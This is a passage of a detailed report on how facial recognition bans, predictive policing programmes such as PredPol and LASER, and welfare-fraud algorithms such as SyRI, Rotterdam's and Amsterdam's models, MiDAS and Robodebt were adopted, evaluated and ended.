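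As of late 2026, no reported vote has legalised live alerts or closed the gap. Stanley infers that police still use the system, but his latest records date from November 2025. The camera network was still running in mid-2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The city has been wary of some other surveillance. In August 2026, the council required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* that the city refused in September to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing.

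Lagarde argues that his network is accountable because anyone who hosts a camera can unplug it. But that lets only bar owners and householders stop the scanning, not the people walking past. The council could at least remove any cameras on city property. Stanley says the police had allowed Project NOLA to install some there.

### Why did New Orleans and Virginia reverse their bans?

In 2021 Virginia's legislature banned local police from using facial recognition, but from 1 July 2022 it allowed them to use it under certain conditions. The software must be at least 98 per cent accurate in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, with little variation between demographic groups. Police may not scan faces in real time or use a match as probable cause for a warrant, and misuse can be a misdemeanour. A Reuters report of May 2022, reprinted in Carrier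 Management, described these conditions and the campaigns against bans elsewhere.

Rising crime helps to explain the timing in New Orleans. Homicide reports over two years had been 67 per cent higher than in the previous two, and the police chief told reporters that technology was needed to solve the crimes. But Kirkpatrick asked for stronger powers in 2025, when violent crime was at historic lows, according to the Post. The rise in homicides probably won council votes for something the police would have wanted anyway.

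Lobbying by suppliers explains more in Virginia than in New Orleans, where the reported pressure came from the mayor, the police, and civic and business groups. Virginia state senator Scott Surovell said company lobbyists had little input into the ban but came prepared the following year. Lashrecse Aird, who led the effort to pass the ban, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

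Both bans had also lost their main sponsors. Aird had left the Virginia legislature, and Williams had left the New Orleans council to become district attorney. By 2025, Williams was defending Project NOLA's alerts, comparing Lagarde to a neighbour, "Miss Johnson", who looks out of her window and reports a crime. It's unclear how much either departure mattered, since neither sponsor alone could have stopped a majority.

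Better software gave legislators another reason to reconsider the bans. NIST had found large improvements in accuracy, and tests by the Department of Homeland Security found little difference across skin tone and gender. But in the same month, the federal agency that oversees contractors reported that major products disproportionately failed to match African Americans. Greater accuracy also does not weaken the case for anonymity in public, and Virginia kept its ban on real-time scanning while allowing searches after a crime.

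A moratorium can expire without a vote to repeal it. State senators added an expiry date of 1 January 2023 to California's 2019 ban on facial recognition in police body cameras. To keep the ban, its supporters had to win again, amid news reports about shoplifting and smash-and-grab robberies.

### The police defence of outside searches

Police argue that they can lawfully use information from another agency, and that ignoring it would be irresponsible. Sena told MacMillan that if his centre identified a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". The legal argument is strong where a ban expressly exempts other agencies' systems, as Pittsburgh's does, but weak in San Francisco, where the police department conceded that its officers' requests broke the law.

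The claim that these searches solve serious crimes has some support. When Leander police sent back photographs of a man suspected of charging at someone with a knife, an Austin officer replied, "That's him!" Prosecutors charged the man with aggravated assault. Another Leander search pointed to Tyrell Johnson, 20, as a suspect in an armed robbery. Johnson said he was innocent, while prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber. Both men were awaiting trial when MacMillan wrote, so neither case yet showed that the search had found the right person.

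Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests. The Post could not verify this number or tell whether the system had misidentified anyone, because neither the city nor the nonprofit publishes a full list. The cases of the two escapees are better evidence that live scanning can find people quickly. But police already knew who they were looking for, and a city could write a narrow exception for escaped prisoners without allowing alerts for purse snatching.

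### What makes a ban last?

Logs work if they cover everything officers receive. San Francisco's five searches became known because the law required an annual report on surveillance technology. New Orleans also required reports, but they covered requests to the state fusion centre, and the police left out Project NOLA. A better log would record every facial recognition result that reaches an officer, whoever produced it and whether or not anyone requested it.

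Audits have a similar weakness if they start from the department's own list. The federal audit in New Orleans reviewed the 19 official requests and did not mention Project NOLA. An auditor could instead sample arrests and ask how police identified each suspect. That would be slower, but it might catch searches that officers never logged.

Private lawsuits have done little so far, and a right to sue is of little use to people who never learn that software picked them out. The San Francisco gun case came close to testing a ban in court, because city officials insisted the law barred police from using the fusion centre's match. The Markup reported that a trial was due in March 2021, but neither it nor MacMillan's later article records a ruling on the ban. Secure Justice's legal action against the San Francisco police concerned overdue policies, not face searches.

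Excluding evidence could be a stronger deterrent, since police care about winning cases. In her email to Lagarde, Kirkpatrick wrote that she did not want to lose cases against violent criminals over violations of the ordinance. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on information the police had obtained by violating San Francisco's ban.

But police usually treat a match as a lead and then gather other evidence, so the match never reaches the court. Prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about the match. In New Orleans, officers left facial recognition out of their reports on most of the arrests for which the Post obtained detailed records. An exclusion rule like Minneapolis's therefore needs a second rule requiring disclosure of every search to the defence.

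Police are also gaining more outside sources of facial recognition. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security plans to give local police the app that federal immigration agents use, and that some officers already have it. Officers with the app no longer need to ask someone in a neighboring town to run a search for them.

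## Who ended predictive policing programmes, and why?

Police chiefs ended more of the best-known predictive policing programmes than councils or courts did. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) dropped two, in 2019 and 2020, after a long campaign by local activists. The Los Angeles Times reported that Santa Cruz, California, then became the first US city to ban predictive policing outright. New Orleans banned it six months later, along with facial recognition. Police have less reason to get around these decisions by asking a neighbouring force for help, since a forecast for another town is useless to them. But suppliers have kept selling similar products under new names.

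### How the forecasts work

In 2011, the LAPD began using PredPol, software that forecasts where crime will happen. According to the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, the software analysed the type, place and time of crimes recorded over ten years. It then marked red boxes on a map, each about 500 by 500 feet, where it forecast crime in the next 12 hours. Officers drove to the boxes between radio calls so that people would see them there. Los Angeles used the software only for car theft and theft from cars.

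In the model that PredPol's founders published, each place has a background rate of crime, and every new crime raises the rate for a while. Suppose a box normally has two car crimes every 100 days, and each new one adds another two per 100 days, an increase that halves every week. After one car crime yesterday and one a week ago, the rate is 2 + 1.8 + 1, or 4.8 per 100 days. That is more than double the usual rate, so the box may well appear on the day's map, but the chance of a car crime there in the next 12 hours is only about 2.4 per cent.

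The LAPD's other programme, Operation LASER (Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration), chose both places and people to target. Its designers compared it to a surgeon removing tumours. To choose people, police analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after stopping someone, then gave each person a points score. From 2017, a person got five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for every violent-crime arrest and every gun incident in the past two years, and one for each "quality police contact".

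A man on parole whom the police had recorded as a gang member, with two violent-crime arrests, one gun incident and three such contacts, would therefore have 28 points. Each of the department's geographic Areas was supposed to list at least the 12 people with the most points, however violent the Area was. Officers received a bulletin with the man's photograph, address and vehicle. They might send him a letter, check whether he was obeying his parole conditions or knock on his door. The approved bulletin included a warning that his place on the list was not a legal reason to stop him.

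Chicago's Strategic Subject List used a statistical model in place of hand-counted points. It scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as either the attacker or the victim. The score depended on their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, guns and drugs, and whether they had been shot. A young man who had been arrested several times and shot could score high even if he had never been convicted of a crime.

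### How arrests feed back into forecasts

If police concentrate on one neighbourhood, they will make most of their arrests there, and the arrests will seem to justify sending more police. EFF calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but last year police made 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second. If police use software that ranks neighbourhoods by arrests, they will send extra patrols to the first. Those patrols see more of the dealing there and make 80 arrests, while the second neighbourhood stays at 40. The gap has doubled from 20 arrests to 40, even though the amount of dealing is the same.

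This effect is stronger with some kinds of crime data than others. People usually report a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby, so PredPol's forecasts in Los Angeles were less vulnerable to it than forecasts of drug crime would have been. Reporting can introduce a different bias, because some groups report crimes more often than others. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites federal research showing that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to do so. In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities.

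LASER was more vulnerable because officers supplied the arrests, gang labels and contacts that earned people points, and the bulletins then encouraged officers to look for the people with the most points. Each stop could add another point if the officer's card mentioned a gun.

There is less evidence that PredPol changed whom police arrested. A study of a trial in Los Angeles compared the software with maps drawn by crime analysts and found no statistically significant difference in the proportion of arrests that were of minorities. But the trial could not have detected a bias that the software and the analysts shared. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared forecasts with arrests in 11 police departments and found that the arrest rate in a given area was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. Neither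 study looked at a list of people like LASER's.

### How Los Angeles dropped both programmes

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report on predictive policing in May 2018 and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The coalition also sued the city for records of how LASER affected residents. The Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, held a special hearing in July and ordered a review on 14 August.

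The department stopped issuing its lists of offenders that same month, before the auditors had reported anything. It didn't tell the public, who learned of the decision only the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

The inspector general's report, published on 12 March 2019, showed that many stations had not followed LASER's rules. The database listed 637 people, 112 of whom had no points. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for violent crime. Auditors visited eight stations and found that five chose some people on officers' informal recommendations and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. The written instructions had no definition of a "quality" contact and no rule for arrests that never led to a conviction.

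The department's targeting of places was as hard to evaluate as its targeting of people. The department measured how long police cars spent in LASER's target zones, but 51 per cent of the recorded hours in 2018 came from cars that were not in service. Three zones included police buildings, so time that cars spent parked there counted as crime prevention. PredPol's records had similar problems. One system recorded 3,877 hours of patrols in PredPol boxes in the Devonshire Area, while another recorded 901. About 74 per cent of visits to the boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, and the most visited box contained a police building.

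Some of the findings favoured the department. The racial make-up of the active list roughly matched that of people arrested for violent crime, though this is reassuring only if the arrests were fair. Officers who looked for people on the list usually failed to find them. The Office of the Inspector General linked only one complaint and one use of force to the programme, but for about half of the recorded activity it could not tell whether LASER was the reason. It recommended stricter selection and better oversight, and did not call for the programme to end.

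On 9 April, commissioners questioned whether the programmes worked. Police chief Michel Moore told them the programmes had helped bring crime to its lowest level in years. The next day he and other senior officers ended LASER. The department's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the data was "inconsistent" and that officers would reassess it. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith gave a different reason, saying the programmes had "eroded public trust".

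PredPol lasted another year. In October 2019, the commission's president asked the inspector general to keep checking whether the software disproportionately affected some communities. The Los Angeles Times (2019) had already reported that a nonprofit run by commissioner Sandra Figueroa-Villa took $7,500 from PredPol in 2014, when the company was hoping to expand within the LAPD. She said she had accepted the money at the mayor's request, but she had not disclosed it at earlier meetings. Also in October 2019, the coalition organised a letter from 450 academics rejecting the thinking behind the software.

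Moore immediately ended the use of PredPol in a memo dated 15 April 2020. BuzzFeed News reported that he blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic in the memo. Moore said the software would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars that the department needed for more central work, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). A year earlier, the inspector general had found that the company was supplying the software free. The department was therefore probably deciding whether to start paying for it, which would have made it much easier to give up. Hamid Khan, a coordinator of the coalition, rejected the budget explanation and credited "the community rising up".

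### Did the software work?

The best evidence for PredPol comes from a controlled trial in three police areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, England. The researchers compared the software's forecasts with those of crime analysts, who mostly used maps of past crime. Crime was almost twice as likely in the places the software chose as in those the analysts chose. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the software reduced expected crime by 7.4 per cent, about twice the reduction from patrols that followed the analysts. Some of the researchers had helped to found the company, which is a reason for caution. But the trial did test whether crime falls when officers act on the forecasts, which is what police most need to know.

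The Markup ran a narrower test in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Its reporters compared 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with crimes reported to the police. They left out every box that officers had visited, because a patrol might have deterred the crime. A forecast counted as correct if the right type of crime happened in the box during the police shift. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

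Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or under half a per cent, were correct. For robberies and aggravated assaults, 32 of 5,722 forecasts were correct, matching 20 of the 139 reported incidents. The software did worse on burglaries, where more than 10,000 forecasts matched 8 of 116 incidents.

Most forecasts of a rare event in a small area will fail even if the software is good at finding risky places, so a fairer test than these figures is whether it beats chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot box placed at random would have contained a robbery or aggravated assault in roughly 0.05 per cent of shifts. The software's predictions were right 0.6 per cent of the time, about 12 times as often. The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for these crimes.

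A police force can do better than chance without paying for software. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of reported crime happened on 4.5 per cent of the city's blocks. Patrolling only those blocks would cover about 11 times as much reported crime as patrolling the same number of blocks chosen at random. If Plainfield's crime is similarly concentrated, the software was probably no better at forecasting robberies than an officer who knew the area. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department complained, the company warned that its software might not work well in places with little crime.

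Plainfield's police said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so the test can't show whether using them that way would have prevented crime. The police had paid $20,500 for the first year and agreed to pay $15,500 for the second. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the police got rid of the software because they hardly used it, and that the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme.

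The evidence for lists of people is weaker. LASER's research partner, the consultancy Justice & Security Strategies, credited the programme with reducing homicides in one Area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But the firm had helped to design LASER, and homicides in one Area can change from year to year for many reasons. Auditors found that violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside LASER's zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4 per cent outside them. A RAND Corporation study of 426 people on a 2013 version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List found that they were no less likely to be shot than a comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

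### Who ended the other programmes?

Chicago's police retired their list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general published a review criticising unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions. RAND's unfavourable results had been public for three years when the police retired the list, so they were not enough to end the programme quickly.

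In Europe, police and ministries ended two programmes for mainly practical reasons. Police in Durham, England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from 2016 to 2020, according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022). HART estimated whether someone under arrest would reoffend within two years, and officers used it to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. The force said it stopped because of the resources needed to update and supervise the model properly. From 2015 to 2019, the German state of Baden-Württemberg used PRECOBS, software that forecast burglaries on the theory that burglars soon return to the same neighbourhood. An evaluation found at most a modest effect, and the software had less data to work with as burglaries became less common.

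Pittsburgh's decision is harder to explain by poor results. The city suspended its pilot in December 2019, and Mayor Bill Peduto announced this the following June, amid the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. A year-long field experiment by the pilot's designers at Carnegie Mellon University had found about 25 per cent less serious violent crime in patrolled areas than in similar areas without the patrols. The reduction came from foot patrols, not car patrols. But the pilot had run for more than a year without residents' knowledge, and good results could not make up for the lack of consent.

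In Santa Cruz, the police chief had already suspended PredPol in 2017, so the council's ban in June 2020 did not shut down a running programme. It did prevent a later chief from reinstating the software unilaterally. Los Angeles had no such protection, because the chief's memo applied only to PredPol and left the department free to choose another product.

Public pressure seems to have done more than poor results to end the most contested programmes. Los Angeles suspended its offender lists after a public hearing and before the audit, while Chicago kept its list for three years after a bad evaluation. Poor results were enough where the police had little use for the software, as in Plainfield. They also helped campaigners in Los Angeles, because after eight years the department could not show that PredPol reduced crime and had little to justify the cost when money ran short. The budget probably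 explains why PredPol ended in April 2020, and the campaign helps to explain why it was among the first things cut.

### What survived the withdrawals?

When the LAPD ended LASER, its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the department still planned to use data tools to fight crime and was considering how to proceed. Moore wrote to the Police Commission that crime reduction strategies were "never static".

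PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and began to sell more general tools for managing patrols. In 2022 it offered police in San Ramon, California, three packages. Only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's patrol software. It was also acquiring Geolitica's patents, according to a Wired report quoted in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing*. SoundThinking told The Markup that it planned to use some of Geolitica's algorithms but had not bought any of its crime-prediction code. It had little need for that code because it had owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, since 2018.

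The patrol software is now called ResourceRouter. According to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter*, the software builds a separate risk model for each type of crime, using past crimes, the weather, the time of day, upcoming events and where alcohol is sold. It then turns the forecasts into patrol assignments for each shift. Supervisors can add their own zones and see how long officers spend in each one.

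SoundThinking advertises ResourceRouter as unlike "traditional predictive policing systems". Unlike LASER, it doesn't score people or use arrests, and it leaves out minor offences that police mostly discover themselves. It also limits how often it sends officers to the same place. These rules should weaken the feedback loop, but they come from the company's own description, and customers would need independent tests to know how well they work. Like PredPol, ResourceRouter still forecasts where crime will happen and sends police there. A city that cancelled a contract with PredPol could buy ResourceRouter without breaking any promise, whereas a ban on software that forecasts crime would probably cover both.

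SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, but did not say how many customers it had. The company promotes the product as a way to cope with staff shortages. The police chief of East Chicago, Indiana, said it had helped him run a department budgeted for nearly 100 officers with only 50. The investment firm Transom Capital completed its purchase of SoundThinking in November 2026, according to the company's *Press Releases*.

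Cities can also use crime forecasts to decide where to improve neighbourhoods, rather than where to send patrols. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, which combines crime records with information about land use, and found that many aggravated assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. This approach still uses predictive policing to find dangerous places, but it depends on other city departments having the money to improve them.

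Britain has continued with both designs despite Durham's withdrawal. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 32 police forces had used software to forecast where crime would happen, and 11 had used it to predict who would commit crime. That April, the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could identify people likely to kill. The ministry first called the study the "homicide prediction project", then renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", and said it was only for research. In August 2025, the government announced £4 million for an interactive map to forecast crime across England and Wales, and it wants the map working by 2030.

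## How were welfare-fraud and benefits algorithms stopped?

Lawsuits did much more to stop benefits algorithms than to stop predictive policing, partly because someone who loses money or care has a specific loss to sue over. A Dutch court struck down the law behind a fraud-detection system called SyRI, and American courts rejected two formulas for allocating home care. While facing lawsuits, Michigan and Australia stopped making automated accusations against benefit claimants. Rotterdam and Amsterdam dropped their models without a court order.

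Governments adopted these tools to save money and to use their staff's time better. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. Amsterdam also wanted to bother fewer innocent people. Until 2007 the city visited every welfare applicant at home, and more than half of its investigations of applications still found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Arkansas argued that its formula for allotting home care was more consistent than the judgement of individual nurses.

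### The court case against SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch government agencies combine their records to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data that the agencies could link, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

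A group of agencies, such as a city and the tax authority, would ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project. A separate foundation replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator of fraud, and more for rarer ones. One possible indicator was claiming social assistance as a single person while receiving the healthcare allowance for a married couple. If someone's total passed a cut-off, the foundation restored their name and sent the file to government analysts, who decided whether to report the person as worth investigating.

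The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Agencies launched five projects from 2015 onwards, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. Only two were carried out, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. In July 2019, a majority of Rotterdam's council was willing to let a project in the Bloemhof and Hillesluis neighbourhoods continue. Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb stopped it anyway because he doubted that it was lawful, according to a letter to the council from the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021).

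By then, a coalition had sued the state. Its members were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, Platform Burgerrechten, the campaign group Privacy First, an association of psychotherapists, a national council of benefit claimants and two writers. They began the case in March 2018, and FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a government to interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic well-being.

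On 5 February 2020 the judges ruled that the law behind SyRI lacked the safeguards needed to justify such a large intrusion. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. They also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

Secrecy was the main problem. The state said it had validated the risk model, but it gave the judges no way to check. Nobody had to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them, so it was hard to see how they could defend themselves. Each agency decided for itself whether its data was necessary, and no independent body reviewed the whole collection beforehand. The judges found a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of poverty or an immigrant background, and they had no way to tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. They did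 not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

This reasoning helps people challenge a system they cannot inspect, because the secrecy itself counted against the state. It also leaves a government free to try again with a more open model and an independent review.

The ruling did less for the people SyRI was meant to check. The court refused to hear the claims of the two writers and the council of benefit claimants, so only the jurists, the civil rights groups and the psychotherapists won. It declared that the SyRI provisions did not bind those groups or the people they represented, which in Privacy First's case meant every Dutch citizen. But it would not order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

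State secretary Tamara van Ark told parliament in April 2020 that no SyRI projects were running and that the ministry would not process new requests. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), she explained that she would not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved effective. She wanted to develop a new instrument instead.

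### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

Some accounts merge SyRI with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which came to light at about the same time but involved a different system. In that scandal, the benefits authorities falsely accused parents of fraud (estimates range from more than 20,000 to nearly 35,000 parents) and drove families into debt by demanding repayment. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

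To help choose which parents to investigate, the authorities used a machine learning model that treated nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International found that the model adapted over time without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. It is still unclear how much of the harm came from the model, because officials also selected parents in other ways. The SyRI ruling did not cover this model. The authorities used it from 2013 and abandoned it after the scandal became public in 2019.

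The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos discovered that agencies had continued to profile dozens of low-income neighbourhoods after the SyRI ruling, according to Lighthouse's *The Algorithm Addiction*. Some of these projects used the model from the childcare scandal to flag suspicious addresses. Others looked at water and electricity use, or flagged single mothers who had had a baby while on welfare.

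The ruling did not prevent this because it struck down the provisions on SyRI but not the broader section that let agencies form alliances and exchange data. Van Ark had told parliament that such cooperation should continue. After the journalists published their findings in 2022, the responsible minister ordered an external review. The government later announced an end to all neighbourhood projects aimed at benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*. The claimants thought they had defeated the practice in court, but it took a second campaign, by journalists, to stop it.

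A newer data-sharing law, in force since 1 March 2025, governs four partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering and complex care and safety cases, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). It is not a direct successor to SyRI and, unlike SyRI's rules, it requires agencies to notify people when they exchange their data. FNV and the council of benefit claimants still feared that the law would lead to new benefits scandals, Computable reported. The Dutch government has not given up profiling in general. In October 2026, its Digital Government site was advertising a technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms.

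### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It combined 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1. Each tree contained up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and corrected errors left by the trees before it. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the city ranked everyone by score and referred people in the top 10 per cent for re-examination.

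The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, and the training data did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 per cent better at finding problems than random selection. If random checks found problems in 10 of every 100 cases, for example, checks chosen by the model would find them in 15, and the city would still examine the other 85 people without finding a problem. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another measure of the model's performance for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing".

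In April 2021, Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published a critical report titled *gekleurde technologie*. The office warned that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a risk factor, and found that people could not see what part the algorithm had played in their selection. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten asked the council to halt all such profiling immediately. They pointed out that the city could have helped people with poor literacy fill in their forms instead of putting them on a list of suspects.

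The city suspended the model in mid-2021. An investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center attributes the decision to the audit, while the city told Lighthouse that its own assessments had found bias it couldn't remove. Both may be true. But the city also admitted that it had never run a script in the model's code to check whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scores.

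The best-known evidence against the model came later. Lighthouse obtained the model in autumn 2022, after nearly two years of requests, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data in the code of a web page. The journalists made two copies of the data, labelled everybody in one as a man and everybody in the other as a woman, and compared the scores, then did the same for other characteristics. Being a woman, being young, being a parent, being short of money and speaking poor Dutch each raised a person's score. Lighthouse could not test whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcomes.

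Rotterdam last used the model in 2021, two years before Lighthouse published its investigation. The Pulitzer Center's article on Amsterdam is therefore wrong to say that the investigation eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend the system. In 2023 the city paused development of a new model, as its executive told the council in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023).

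Nissewaard, a smaller Dutch municipality, also dropped a welfare algorithm in 2021. The research institute TNO had reviewed the software and found that it gave different results for the same input, according to answers given to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its designers chose a type of algorithm whose results people could explain, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

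In March 2022, an advisory council that included benefit recipients told the city to stop the experiment. The council argued that it was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city had already reduced the number of variables in response to the council's concerns, but it went ahead with the project, and the council had no power to prevent this.

When the city tested the model on recent applications, it found a strong bias against migrants. The figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also show that which group the model treated unfairly depends on how fairness is defined. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of all Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch applicant was about 30 per cent more likely to face a needless investigation. But the model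 was unfair to Dutch applicants if fairness is measured only among the people it flagged, because it was wrong about 39.6 per cent of the Dutch applicants in that group and 33.3 per cent of the others.

Both results are possible because the model flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, removing one kind of disparity usually makes another worse. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

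The designers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the opposite for people with Western nationalities. In tests, this removed most of the difference between the two groups.

The improvement disappeared in a 2023 pilot, when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias also reversed, making it 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than others. The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers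 flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but nobody could explain the reversed bias as simply.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The project manager had wanted another year to improve the model, but Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the decision to the council. Lighthouse's figures, which the city calculated, support Groot Wassink's more negative view.

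The city had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought this avoided the problem. He has a point, but the caseworkers' bias doesn't justify adopting a model that finds no more errors and subjects more people to investigation. By March 2025, the city had no plans to try again, according to Harry Bodaar, its welfare policy adviser.

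### Automated accusations in Michigan and Australia

In Amsterdam and Rotterdam, a high score led to a check by a person, but software at Michigan's unemployment agency could find someone guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. From October 2013, the software, called MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records. It sometimes wrongly spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so that they appeared to have worked in weeks when they were unemployed. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not reply in time, the software treated them as having committed fraud.

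The agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings later that year. When it reviewed 22,427 of them, it found that 93 per cent were wrong. In all, about 40,000 people were falsely accused through MiDAS. The system continued to process claims, but staff made the decisions on fraud.

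Australia's Robodebt scheme also used averages to create debts. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to explain. If the person couldn't produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the agency calculated a debt from the average.

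Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full A$550 in each. She then stops claiming and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year, earning A$2,000 in each. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency treats that average as her actual income in the fortnights when she claimed. An income of A$1,000 would have reduced her benefit by 60 per cent of A$900, or A$540. The agency therefore demands A$540 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$7,020, although she owes nothing.

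The government piloted the method in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. By the end of that year, people were publicly disputing their debts, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The agency generally accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept using the method. When Madeleine Masterton challenged the method in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

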